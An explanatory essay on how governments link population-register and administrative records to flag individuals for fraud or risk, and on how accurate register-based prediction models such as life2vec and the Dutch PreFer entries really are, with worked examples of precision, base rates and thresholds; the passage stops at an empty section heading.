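# Predicting individuals from population registers: ethical limits and the risk of targeting by the state

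## Population registers, risk scores and the steps from record to decision

A population register is a continuously updated official list of everyone living in a country. A typical entry gives a person's name, address, date and place of birth, sex, citizenship and marital status, and officials amend it when the person moves house, marries, emigrates or dies. Governments use these lists to collect taxes, draw up electoral rolls, assign children to schools and call up conscripts. Because the lists cover nearly everyone, statisticians also use them to describe the population as a whole. More recently, authorities have joined them to records of income, benefits, schooling and health to estimate which residents have probably broken a rule or will need help. A state engages in individual targeting when it uses such data to single out named people for scrutiny, penalty or force. Most of the ethical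 and legal dispute about registers concerns the shift from describing the population to acting on individuals.

The UN Statistics Division's *Population registers* gives a definition from 1969 that covers both "continuous recording" and "coordinated linkage" of selected information about each resident. Because the definition includes linkage, a population register need not itself contain anyone's occupation or exam results. Another register can hold them, as long as an official can match the two entries to the same person. Joining records in this way is called record linkage. The tax, benefit, school, address and hospital records that public bodies collect in the course of their work are called register data.

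### How agencies join the records

Linking records is easy where all agencies use the same number for each resident. The Nordic countries adopted this system early. *Register-based statistics in the Nordic countries* (2007), a review by Nordic statisticians for the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), dates the central registers of Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland to between 1964 and 1969, and unique personal identity numbers came in with them. Registers of education, income and employment followed. By 1981 Denmark could hold a census entirely from its registers, the first country to do so.

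Even the Danish register, which is updated daily, does not include everyone. *Using population registers for migration and integration research* explains that entry depends on a person's right to reside. Citizens of the European Economic Area can ask to join only if they plan to stay longer than three months.

The Netherlands works in much the same way. Anyone registered in its Personal Records Database automatically receives a citizen service number, the BSN. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Citizen service number (BSN)*, government organisations can use the number to find a resident's details, so residents do not have to give them to each organisation. Hospitals, health insurers and schools use the number too. RvIG, the Dutch agency for identity data, says the tax administration, benefit agencies and pension funds are among the bodies that rely on the database when they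 make decisions about people.

The United Kingdom has no population register and no personal identification number shared by all its services. Its authorities compare separate databases instead. The largest such exercise is the National Fraud Initiative, which began in 1993 when thirteen London boroughs matched housing benefit claims against student awards. Over 1,100 organisations now supply data, according to the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative Report 2022*. The data include payrolls, pension lists, benefit claims and housing waiting lists. Software looks for pairs of entries that seem inconsistent, such as a council tax discount for people who live alone and an electoral roll entry listing two adults at the same address.

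The Public Sector Fraud Authority reports £510 million in outcomes from the National Fraud Initiative across the UK for 2022 to 2024. Much of that is an estimate of money that would otherwise have been lost, including £385 million of the £478 million reported for England. Audit Scotland's *National fraud exercise saves millions* (2026) reports a further £21.7 million for Scotland since 2024. The authority is now moving from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Work and Pensions (*National Fraud Initiative*), so the exercise will soon belong to a department that pays benefits.

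### Two uses of one wage report

In Norway, the same record can serve quite different purposes. Since January 2015, employers have filed one monthly report on pay and employment instead of five separate forms. According to the Norwegian Tax Administration's *About a-ordningen*, the reports cover 260,000 employers and 4.6 million employees and pensioners. They go to the tax administration, the labour and welfare administration (NAV) and Statistics Norway.

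In statistical use, personal records describe a group, with no consequence for any person in it. Statistics Norway, for example, combines a nurse's pay for March with that of many other people to publish salary statistics. In administrative use, an authority uses personal records to decide something about a named person. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, can look up the same pay entry to work out the nurse's sick pay, or to check whether she drew unemployment benefit in a month when she had a full wage. Many countries protect the distinction with a rule of statistical confidentiality, which forbids officials to use data held for statistics in decisions about individuals.

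A mistake in a register matters more for a decision about one person than for a statistic. If the hospital entered the nurse's March pay wrongly, the national average hardly changes, but her sick pay may well be wrong. She can log in and see the error, but only the organisation that sent the figure can correct it, according to the Norwegian Tax Administration's *My income and employments*. Register data can also mislead without containing an error, because administrative registers follow administrative definitions. UNECE gives the example of a population register that holds a person's legal residence when a statistician wants to know the actual one. Statisticians can allow for this in their tables, but a caseworker with a single file cannot, and neither can a claimant who does not sleep at his legal address.

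### From record to decision

Most of the argument has been about systems that make predictions, rather than those that only look up a fact such as a wage. Predictive systems have more steps: records, linkage, label, model, score, threshold, flag, investigation, decision and appeal.

For example, a city might pay housing benefit to 10,000 households. It holds records of the claims and can obtain others from the tax office and the population register. Staff link these by identity number, so that each claimant becomes one row in a table. To train a model, the city also needs past cases with known outcomes. Its inspectors might have examined 2,000 claims over several years and marked each one "correct" or "incorrect". These marks are the labels, and a model trained on them learns to predict only the label. If inspectors wrote "incorrect" for honest mistakes as well as for deceit, the model's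 predictions cannot distinguish a confused claimant from a dishonest one.

The model is a procedure for finding which combinations of entries tended to go with "incorrect". It may be a short table of points that an official could apply by hand, or a machine-learning system on the scale of life2vec, which researchers trained on Danish registers to predict the course of people's lives. Before anyone looks at the claims, the city runs the model on its current claimants and gives each a risk score, which ranks them by how closely their records resemble those of people with the outcome in question.

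Officials then choose a threshold score. They often base it on staffing, so if inspectors can handle a thousand cases, the threshold is the thousandth-highest score. The city flags everyone at or above the threshold for investigation, and an inspector asks for bank statements or visits the home. The city then decides whether to leave the benefit alone, change it, stop it, demand money back or impose a fine, and the claimant may appeal. Some systems skip the investigation and impose a penalty based on the score.

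The later steps can be hard on people however the city selected them. The Public Sector Fraud Authority describes a case in Luton that began with a simple match between housing benefit and student loan records. The council wrote to the claimant and suspended the claim when they did not reply within a month. After the evidence came in, the council calculated an overpayment of £27,474 over about seven months, began recovering it and classified the case as claimant error.

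### Four outcomes of a flag

Suppose that 500 of the city's 10,000 claimants have incorrect claims and that the city flags 1,000 people. Each claimant falls into one of four groups, depending on whether their claim is correct and whether the city flags them.

| | Claim is incorrect | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 300 found | 700 false positives |
| **Not flagged** | 200 missed | 8,800 rightly left alone |

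The base rate is the share of the population that has the outcome, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 300 of 500, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. A false positive is a flagged person who does not have it. A finance director will tend to care about recall, because the 200 missed cases are lost money, while a claimant who has received a letter will tend to care about precision, because it shows how often such letters go to people who did nothing wrong.

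An authority usually knows only the top row of the table, since it does not investigate people it has not flagged, so it can calculate precision but has to guess at recall. Two councils in the Public Sector Fraud Authority's report show how far precision can vary. Cheshire West and Chester compared council tax accounts with death registrations and received 456 matches. It cleared 428, found two frauds and sixteen errors, and still had ten open, which gives a precision of about 4% among the closed cases. Barnet checked housing benefit against student loans, investigated all 340 matches and found undeclared income in every one. The Fraud Authority chose both as success stories, so neither is a fair sample, and neither council could say how many cases its match had missed. Cheshire West nevertheless called its pilot very worthwhile. Nearly £55,000 of the roughly £70,700 it identified came from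 a single property that had stood empty since its owner's death.

### Profiles, factual checks and anomalies

Both councils compared records and followed up discrepancies, which did not require a model. The difference between this and scoring people by their resemblance to others recurs in most of the legal and moral argument.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) reviews 133 academic publications and calls for a ban on risk profiling in policing, social security and migration. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely individuals or groups are to violate a law or rule. An authority that uses it has no concrete evidence against a person and selects them for enforcement because they resemble past offenders. The definition excludes a police description of a suspect, which is based on evidence about a particular crime.

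Amnesty International argues that looking for past benefit fraud involves the same reasoning as predicting a future offence, although someone might call it detection rather than prediction. In both cases, the official sorts people into groups, estimates how common the offence is in each group and applies that estimate to individual members. This seems right, because the official can be as uncertain about a past event as about a future one.

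A factual check compares what a person declared with a record about that person. If an employer reports one wage to the tax office and the employee reports another, Amnesty International accepts that the office has a legitimate reason to ask for documents or make a correction. The check does not depend on other people's behaviour. It skips the label, model, score and threshold steps of the chain and goes directly from linkage to the flag.

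The Dutch welfare system runs such checks on a very large scale. Each month municipalities send the service numbers of people on social assistance to a foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau. The foundation compares them with data from the tax administration, the employee insurance agency, the student finance agency and the vehicle register, and sends the municipality a signal when something overlaps with the benefit period. In *Vragen van het lid Ceder (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Sociale Zaken* (Ceder and Koolmees, 2021), Ceder, a member of parliament, asked whether the foundation used risk models. Koolmees, the minister, answered that it did not do so for social assistance. He said the signals only translated the conditions of the benefit into data, and nobody received a score. He acknowledged that most of the signals would count as high-risk processing of personal data, which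 requires an impact assessment beforehand.

The minister's figures show how little a factual check may settle. The foundation had issued 5.3 million signals since 2017, a little over 110,000 a month. In 2019 the authorities established 31,000 violations that had cost public money. These two numbers cannot be used to calculate the share of signals that pointed to a violation, because several signals can concern one claimant, a claimant may already have declared the income, and some violations are discovered in other ways. The minister could not supply that share either, because municipalities did not report back what became of the signals.

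The types of signal also differ in how much they prove. *Concurrent signalling*, the government's Algorithm Register entry on the system, lists signals including detention, income, university enrolment and vehicle ownership. A spell in prison during a benefit period bears directly on entitlement, while owning a car may prove little because the car may be worth almost nothing. People write the rules, which do not learn from data, and the municipality decides what to do with each signal. Amnesty International cautions that a factual rule may still discriminate indirectly if it flags marginalised groups far more than others.

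Anomaly detection falls somewhere between the two. It looks for departures from a norm, so what it flags depends on whose norm it uses. A bank that blocks a card after purchases in two distant cities within an hour is comparing the cardholder with her own habits, and the anomaly corresponds fairly well to something a thief would do. Amnesty International argues that welfare agencies using the technique compare claimants with an administrative idea of a normal household, so that three generations in one flat, or a married couple at two addresses, look suspicious even though nobody has declared anything false. On that account, the method is a form of risk profiling that uses family structure as a proxy for conduct. The argument is weaker against a system that compares a claimant's records only with her own earlier ones, which would be closer to what the bank does.

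Factual checks can also drift towards profiling. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* says that nobody may assume fraud from a match until a person has investigated it. It also says that staff use the confirmed results of past investigations to fine-tune the system, though it describes this research as advisory and rules out acting against anyone on that basis alone. The Public Sector Fraud Authority reports work on refining "match risk scoring". Once a council ranks its matches by how earlier ones turned out, a claimant's place in the queue depends on what inspectors found in other people's files, even though the mismatch in her own file is still a fact about her.

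## How register records are turned into predictions, and how accurate they are

The city in the housing benefit example turned each claimant's records into one row of a table before it trained a model. This format is awkward because people have different numbers of jobs and the order of events matters. Someone who fell ill after losing a job has a different history from someone who lost a job after falling ill. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, tried to keep the order by treating a life as a kind of text. Their model, life2vec, appeared online in December 2023 and attracted attention around the world.

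### How life2vec works

The records come from two Danish registers. The Labour Market Account lists each taxable income a resident receives, with details such as job type, industry, municipality and working hours. The National Patient Registry lists hospital contacts and the diagnoses given. The researchers used entries from 2008 to 2015 for 3.25 million residents aged 25 to 70. Each had at least twelve labour records in 2015, so the model learned little about people on the margins of the labour market. People who draw no salary and avoid doctors may hardly appear in the data.

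The researchers put each person's entries in date order and translated each entry into a short "sentence" of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 2,043. A pay entry might become four tokens, for the industry, the town, the income level and the job. The researchers divided income, a continuous quantity, into 100 bands and merged the many thousands of possible diagnoses into 704 categories. Each entry also carries the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. A sentence at the start gives the person's sex, month and year of birth, and whether they come from Denmark or abroad.

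The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which relates each item in a sequence to the others. Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, uses the life sequences alone, with no outcome to predict. The researchers pick 30% of the tokens in a sequence, replace most of them with a blank, and train the model to fill in the gaps from the rest. They also reorder events in some sequences and train the model to detect this. Pretraining gives every token a position in a 280-dimensional space, where tokens that play similar parts in people's lives lie close together. The training data did not indicate that the 100 income tokens stood for amounts of money, yet the model arranged them in order from lowest to highest. It also placed stomach cancer near cancers of the lung and colon.

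In the second stage the researchers add an outcome, such as whether the person died, and continue training the model on people whose outcome they know. The model condenses each life into a vector, a list of numbers that Savcisens and colleagues call a person-summary. It is a weighted average of the person's events, and the weights depend on the outcome, so the same life has one summary for predicting death and another for predicting emigration. A small final network turns the summary into a probability. In the terms used for the city, the outcome is the label and the probability is the risk score.

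### Death within four years

For the main test, the researchers predicted which residents aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from 1 January 2016. They left out older people because many of them die in any case, and younger people because hardly any do. They evaluated the model on 100,000 people whose records were not used to train it.

Their chosen measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which condenses the four outcomes of a flag into one number:

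MCC = (found × rightly left alone − false positives × missed) ÷ √(flagged × not flagged × with the outcome × without it)

The coefficient is 1 when every prediction is right, 0 for guessing and −1 when every prediction is wrong. Always predicting the more common outcome can produce high ordinary accuracy, but it does not raise the coefficient. The city that found 300 incorrect claims, missed 200 and wrongly flagged 700 people would score 0.38. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the coefficient corrected for people whose outcome is unknown because they emigrated or disappeared from the records. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the coefficient depends on how common the outcome is, but the city example gives a rough sense of what 0.41 means.

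The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* compares this with simpler methods. The last column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that a method predicts correctly.

| Method | Corrected MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 0.413 | 78.8% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.369 | 77.8% |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.340 | 76.8% |
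| Logistic regression | 0.149 | 63.9% |
| Life table (age and sex only) | 0.059 | 55.5% |
| Same answer for everyone | 0 | 50% |

The researchers describe life2vec as 11% better than the best alternative, another neural network that read the same sequences. That is a relative gain, from a score of 0.37 to 0.41. The gap between life2vec and the life table is far larger, so a person's recorded history greatly improves on predictions from age and sex alone. Hospital records account for a good part of that gap, since life2vec's score falls to 0.32 without them.

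### What "78% accurate" means

Newspapers mostly reported the figure in the last column. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* gave it as "more than 78 percent accurate", and many readers will have taken this to mean that the model is right about 78 people in every 100. The researchers explained the figure in an FAQ posted within a week of publication (Social Complexity Lab, 2023). Over 95% of people in this age group survive four years, so a program that always answered "survive" would be right more than 95% of the time. To avoid rewarding that, the researchers calculated accuracy as if the test group held 50,000 people who died and 50,000 who lived. On such a group, a coin toss would score 50%, while life2vec scores 78.8%, getting about 21,000 of the 100,000 people wrong.

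The figure therefore applies to an artificial population. It shows that the model separates the two groups fairly well, but in a real population, where deaths are rare, the chance that a person predicted to die will actually die is a good deal lower than 78%.

The model also cannot predict the day or age at which someone will die, according to the FAQ. Yet the Technical University of Denmark's announcement, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023), credited it with predicting "time of death with high accuracy". Communications of the ACM's *LLMs As 'Crystal Ball'?* reports that one newspaper wrote of "eerily exact accuracy", and that Sune Lehmann, who led the work, spent his planned winter holiday correcting such stories. He had chosen to predict death partly because it would catch people's attention, but said he might have picked income if he had known how far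 the story would spread.

Specialists whom Scientific American consulted had trouble interpreting the result. Michael Ludkovski, who works on actuarial science, objected that actuaries estimate a person's risk, with its uncertainty, and do not sort people into dead and not dead. Life2vec produces a probability, but the researchers got their headline scores by counting any probability above one half as a predicted death. They also trained the model on data resampled to include roughly as many deaths as survivals, which tends to push its probabilities well above a real person's risk. An insurer or a hospital would have to recalibrate the probabilities before using them as risk estimates.

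The model's recall was lower for deaths that came later in the four years, and its score differed markedly between residents born in Denmark and those born abroad, perhaps because the data contained fewer people born abroad. The researchers examined the five deaths closest to the region of lowest predicted risk and found two accidents, a brain tumour, a cervical cancer and a heart attack. Records of jobs and hospital visits are unlikely to contain any warning of an accident such as a car crash.

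The same model did worse on other tasks, scoring 0.17 on emigration. When it predicted how a panel of Danes had answered ten survey questions about extraversion, it beat guessing on all but one question, but it was significantly better than the recurrent network on only four. Savcisens and colleagues nevertheless concluded that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

### The Dutch birth challenge

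A larger test of that conclusion came from the Netherlands. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands), a contest to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. A contest has an advantage over a single team's study because the organisers withhold the outcomes from the entrants, who have a strong incentive to look for a better method.

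In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams worked with a Dutch household survey that includes questions about health, values and plans for children. In the second, 45 researchers in twelve teams worked with the registers. The organisers had chosen five of these teams for their survey results and the promise of their methods, and the other seven joined through a summer school. The registers covered 5.9 million residents and included their family ties, addresses, income, wealth, education, jobs and benefits, as well as their networks of relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. Statistics Netherlands kept the registers in a secure environment, and the organisers withheld medical records because they considered them too sensitive.

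PreFer used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a single number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when recall and precision are both high, and it ignores people whom a model correctly predicts will have no child. The best register model scored 0.59, with a recall of 64% and a precision of 55%. In a group of 1,000 residents, about 150 had a child. The model predicted a child for about 175 people, of whom 96 had one and 79 did not, and it missed 54 others who had a child.

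| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers: simple demographic model | 0.19 | 49% | 12% | 85% |
| Registers: best entry | 0.59 | 55% | 64% | 87% |
| Survey: stated plans for children only | 0.64 | 76% | 55% | 86% |
| Survey: best entry | 0.76 | 91% | 66% | 91% |

The demographic model in the first row used only age, sex, partnership, education and existing children. The best entry's F1 score was three times as high, but its accuracy was only two percentage points higher, because 85% of residents had no child and a model that predicts no child for everyone is right about all of them. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the organisers ran the simple model with a threshold of one half, which few residents reach when only 15% have a child, while several teams, including the winners, tuned their thresholds to raise F1. A measure that doesn't depend on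 the threshold gives a better idea of the gain. Given one person who had a child and one who did not, the simple model gives the first a higher score 79% of the time, and the best entry does so 89% of the time. The extra records improved the ranking by a useful amount, but by less than the threefold difference in F1 suggests.

The winning register entry used gradient boosting, a well-established technique that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The team gave it about 100 hand-picked variables and kept the default settings. One rival team built a transformer much like life2vec and pretrained it on about 19 million life sequences. Another fine-tuned a large language model on written biographies. Both rival entries scored 0.57. The language model's score came mainly from a decision-tree prediction that the team had included in each biography, and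 the model did worse without it.

This tie may not show the limit of what transformers can do, because the language model was small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters, and the secure computer restricted each biography to about three pages. Under these conditions, though, any advantage from modelling the order of events in a life was too small to detect, and the simpler method needed much less computing power.

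Training on more people would not have helped much either. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning model on samples of different sizes, its score rose steeply at first and then flattened near 100,000 people, although about 4 million were available. With a sample as small as the survey's, the register model still scored 0.50.

Predictions from the survey were more accurate than those from the registers, although the survey's training set had fewer than 1,000 people whose outcome was known. Part of the difference arose because 22% of the survey group had a child, against 15% in the registers. After the researchers adjusted for that, the survey scored 0.63 and the registers 0.59. The survey model also had the smaller error when they ran both models on the same survey respondents. Its advantage came mostly from two questions that asked people whether they expected to have more children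 and how soon, information that population registers don't contain. A simple model using just those answers scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries did better.

Register records can also contain information about events after their date. Statistics Netherlands works out which unmarried people live together partly from whether they later have a child, so the household types recorded for 2020 partly reflected some births in early 2021. Sivak and colleagues found this leak and removed the people it could have affected. The winner's score fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, but two other entries lost more, one falling from 0.50 to 0.36. An agency that tests a model on its own past records can easily make the same mistake and overestimate how well the model will do on next year's cases.

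### How much is chance

The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. The models may have lacked some relevant information, or those births may have been impossible to predict from anything recorded in 2020. Timing is part of the explanation, since recall was highest for births in the first months of 2021 and fell for later births. A child born in February 2021 had already been conceived when the records stopped, while the parents of a child born in late 2023 might not yet have met.

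For births, researchers can estimate how much is due to chance, because medical studies have measured how often people conceive in a given month and how often pregnancies fail. Sivak and colleagues used these figures to simulate a population, assigning each person an age and specifying whether they had a partner and whether they planned to have a child within three years. Those with a partner and a plan tried continuously, and random draws determined how fertile they were, when they conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. Random contraceptive failure led to some births among couples who had no such plan. The researchers then fitted a model using everyone's age, partnership and plan. Since only chance otherwise affected the outcome, the model's errors show how well even a fully informed model could do.

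That ceiling depends on how many births result from contraceptive failure. If 1% do, the best possible F1 for the register population is about 0.96. If contraceptive failure accounts for all unplanned births, which make up 17% of Dutch births, the best possible F1 is 0.88. Among 337 partnered women in the survey who expected no further child, 12 had one within three years.

In the simulation, couples never separate, change their minds or put off trying, and people without a partner never have a child. Allowing any of these events would lower the ceiling on predictive accuracy. But some of what the simulation counts as luck may have a cause that scientists could in principle measure, such as a genetic difference in fertility. Sivak and colleagues accept this, though they think the necessary data, down to the biology of a single monthly cycle, will probably never be available. Without those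 data, such causes limit prediction in much the same way as chance.

The luck included in the simulation cannot explain the gap between the best register score, 0.59, and the lower ceiling, 0.88. Some of the gap must reflect missing information, since the survey's questions about plans improved the predictions. Some probably reflects other kinds of luck, such as losing a job or meeting a partner, which nobody has managed to simulate. The contest results do not show how much each contributes. Adding more people, using different algorithms and combining the leading entries all failed to close the gap, so missing information and unmodelled luck are the more likely explanations.

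### Hundreds of outcomes

Births and deaths are only two outcomes, and both might be unusual. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, tried to predict 484. They used the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000 and includes extra families with unmarried parents. From data recorded between birth and age 9, the researchers predicted outcomes at age 15, such as whether a school had ever suspended the child, how often the family ate together and what the household earned. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and tested the chosen one on families whose data had not been used to build it.

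In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six of the age-15 outcomes from the same survey. None of their predictions was very accurate, and the best were only modestly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had picked. Cantrell and colleagues wanted to know whether those six outcomes happened to be unusually hard to predict.

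They measured success with R², which compares a model's errors with those of a forecaster who gives everybody the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of the squared errors from predicting the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and 31% of the outcomes scored zero or below.

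A few outcomes were much more predictable. The highest score, 0.63, was for whether the child's parents were married to each other. Height reached 0.62, weight 0.56 and household income 0.53. These outcomes tend to persist, and earlier measurements of them, or of something similar, already existed. For height, a model using only the child's sex and height ranking at age 9 did practically as well as the best model from the whole search. Across all outcomes, the search gained a median of 0.01 over a regression on the single best variable. Outcomes about a parent were more predictable than those about the teenager, with median scores of 0.11 and 0.02.

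The best register model in PreFer had an R² of 0.35, equal to the median for the most predictable tenth of these 484 outcomes. Births therefore seem to be among the easier events to predict, and a model may predict a randomly chosen outcome less accurately than the "moderate" result in the Netherlands suggests.

That comparison needs caution, because a small American survey is weak evidence about registers. The results so far rest on 2,121 families, about half of the usable sample, because Cantrell and colleagues are holding back the other half for a final check. The models had to predict six years ahead, across adolescence, with no data from the years in between. A national register covers millions of people and updates their pay every month, and flexible models usually gain more from such data. But the survey also measured much that no register contains, including how parents set rules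 and how children behaved in class. The study does undermine the assumption that an outcome must be predictable because an agency has a lot of data about the people involved.

### Newer models

Register records can also be turned into text for language models to use in prediction. *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents software that does this with Dutch registers. A paragraph can describe histories that are hard to fit in a table, such as that of a man who lives with his parents in Amsterdam, moves alone to Leeuwarden at 19, and returns within months to live with a girlfriend who has a history of her own. The researchers produced over 100 million biographies, each about three pages long, for 4 million people. They describe the approach as a proof of concept with little evidence yet that it works. Its first serious trial was the language-model entry in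 PreFer.

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, had better results with a larger model of 24 billion parameters, fine-tuned on written life histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German household survey. When they cut a history off at a random point, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the age at which it happened in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best decision-tree method. Most of this gain came from timing, since on the type of event alone the two scored 61.6% and 58.2%. When the next event was a death, the model predicted it 29.8% of the time, almost three times as often as its closest rival, and otherwise nearly always predicted an illness. The model was tested on predicting the next event in a person's recorded history, so its score does not show how well it would identify the people in a whole population who will die within four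 years.

Other groups are training transformers on medical histories to predict disease. Health records are probably the most promising addition to a register, since they raised life2vec's score from 0.32 to 0.41 and PreFer's entrants did not have them. Sivak and colleagues still expect limited gains in predicting births, because most known influences on fertility are individually small. Nobody has yet run the new models across hundreds of outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues intend their method for this, but most of the new models are not yet standardised enough to work with it.

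### Whether accurate individual prediction is possible

Savcisens and colleagues wrote that accurate individual prediction was possible, contrasting their result with the Fragile Families Challenge, whose organisers had argued that prediction had practical limits. They attributed the difference to the detail of their data. This explanation has some merit, because day-by-day records of diagnoses and pay carry more information about a middle-aged person's risk of death than a survey every few years carries about a teenager's school grades.

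The best register model in PreFer scored 0.52 on the ordinary Matthews coefficient, above life2vec's corrected 0.41, and the PreFer paper called that performance moderate. Only one of the coefficients is corrected, and the predicted outcomes were not equally common, so the scores don't reliably show which model is better. But they are similar enough that the disagreement over whether to call such predictions accurate seems to be mostly about wording. Germans Savcisens, first author of the life2vec paper, also co-wrote the PreFer paper.

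The life2vec comparison also left out boosted decision trees, which won both parts of PreFer. Its baselines were life tables, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. Since trees did at least as well as a similar transformer on Dutch births, they might well have narrowed or closed life2vec's lead on Danish deaths. Life2vec's predictions would be just as accurate, but they would no longer suggest that a new kind of model had overcome a limit on prediction.

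Life2vec is better evidence for a weaker claim, that registers can rank people by risk far better than age and sex can. Its developers want it used for research into what shortens lives, where such a ranking is useful, and they forbid its use for judging individuals. An authority that wanted to predict what a named person will do would gain little from enlarging the register beyond 100,000 people, according to PreFer. It would need other facts about each person, and the most helpful ones in PreFer were answers to a question about people's private plans.

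## Why a model can be right about a population and wrong about a person

The moderate accuracy of the PreFer models matters a good deal to an official writing to named residents, but much less to a planner estimating how many school places a district will need. The planner can add up everyone's probabilities, and most of the errors about individual couples cancel out in the total. The official acts on each prediction separately, so an error that affects one resident isn't offset by an error that affects another.

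### Adding up chances

The planner's method works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that of all people with a 15% score, about 15% turn out to have the outcome. In symbols, P(outcome | score = r) = r for every score r. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 people a calibrated score of 15%, and that each of them really has a 15% chance. The expected number with the outcome is 1,000 × 0.15 = 150. Luck will push the actual number up or down, and if one person's outcome has no bearing on another's, the standard deviation gives the typical size of that movement:

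√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 11

Suppose each person in a group of 1,000 independently has a 15% chance of an outcome. The expected number of people with the outcome is 150, and in about 95 such groups out of 100, the actual number will be between 128 and 172. For a million people, the expected number is 150,000 and the standard deviation is about 357. The group is a thousand times larger, but the standard deviation is only about 32 times larger, so the typical error falls from 7.5% of the expected number to about 0.2%.

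Each person's chance is still 15%, whether the group has a thousand people or a million. A forecaster who had to answer yes or no for each of a million people would make the fewest mistakes by answering no every time. That forecaster would be wrong about roughly 150,000 people and could predict that number almost exactly.

The forecast can fail if either assumption is wrong. If the scores are badly calibrated and the true rate is 18%, the forecast for a million people will be about 30,000 too low, and adding more people will not correct the error. Independence fails when something affects many people at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a recession, which would raise everyone's chance of the outcome to 20%, and that the chance is otherwise 10%. The average forecast is still 150,000 people, but the actual number will be close to either 100,000 or 200,000. The standard deviation is now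 about 50,000, or 140 times the earlier figure.

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, found a shared change of this sort in the linked health records of 3.8 million patients in English primary care. They were studying QRISK, which British doctors use to estimate a patient's chance of heart disease or stroke within ten years. Among otherwise similar patients, the rate of disease fell by about 4% with each calendar year, so a model that leaves out the year will tend to overstate the risk of all recent patients together.

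### The same model with a rarer outcome

Flags have a further difficulty, because the share of them that are correct depends on how common the outcome is. The best register model in PreFer identified 64% of the residents who had a child and 91% of those who did not. Among 1,000 residents, that makes 96 correct flags and about 77 false ones, which are 9% of the 850 people who had no child. (The earlier figure of 79 came from the rounded precision of 55%.)

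Now suppose that a model with the same two rates looks for something that only 1% of people have done. Ten people in the 1,000 have done it, and the model flags about six of them. It also flags 9% of the remaining 990, which is 89 people. Precision has fallen from 55% to about 7%, although the model treats each kind of person exactly as before. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

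The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 9%.

| Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 people | False positives per 1,000 people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 96 | 77 | 56% |
| 5% | 32 | 86 | 27% |
| 1% | 6 | 89 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 90 | 0.7% |

A flag from this model multiplies the odds by 0.64 ÷ 0.09, or about seven. If the odds of a birth are 15 to 85, a flag raises them to a little better than even. If they are 1 to 99, a flag raises them only to about 7 to 99. The second case is hypothetical, since the PreFer model was not designed for rare events and one trained on a rarer outcome would have different rates. But a model would need to be much better than PreFer's winner for most of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%.

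An agency can reduce the number of false positives by raising the threshold, but it then misses more cases. Sivak and colleagues report results for the winner at only one threshold, so results at other thresholds depend on an assumption. A simple one is that the scores of people with the outcome and the scores of everyone else form two bell curves of the same width, with centres 1.7 standard deviations apart. This reproduces the 64% and the 91%. It also implies that, given one person with the outcome and one without, the model scores the first higher 89% of the time, which matches what Sivak and colleagues measured. With 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the outcome, the results are as follows.

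| Threshold | Found | Missed | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 3,350 | 3% |
| As in PreFer | 64 | 36 | 891 | 7% |
| High | 27 | 73 | 99 | 21% |
| Very high | 8 | 92 | 10 | 45% |

Even at the very high threshold, where the model misses 92 of 100 cases, more than half of the people it flags have done nothing. That row is the least certain because it depends on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores may well differ.

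The right threshold for flagging someone depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard rule, which is to flag a person when the probability exceeds the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a missed case. If wrongly accusing someone is nine times as bad as missing an offender, the threshold should be 90%. A city that sets its threshold by the number of inspectors it has also weighs the two errors, perhaps without noticing. If it can inspect a thousand people, the thousandth-highest score is 12%, and the scores are calibrated, the city is acting as though a missed case were about seven times as bad as a false positive.

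### One person, many groups

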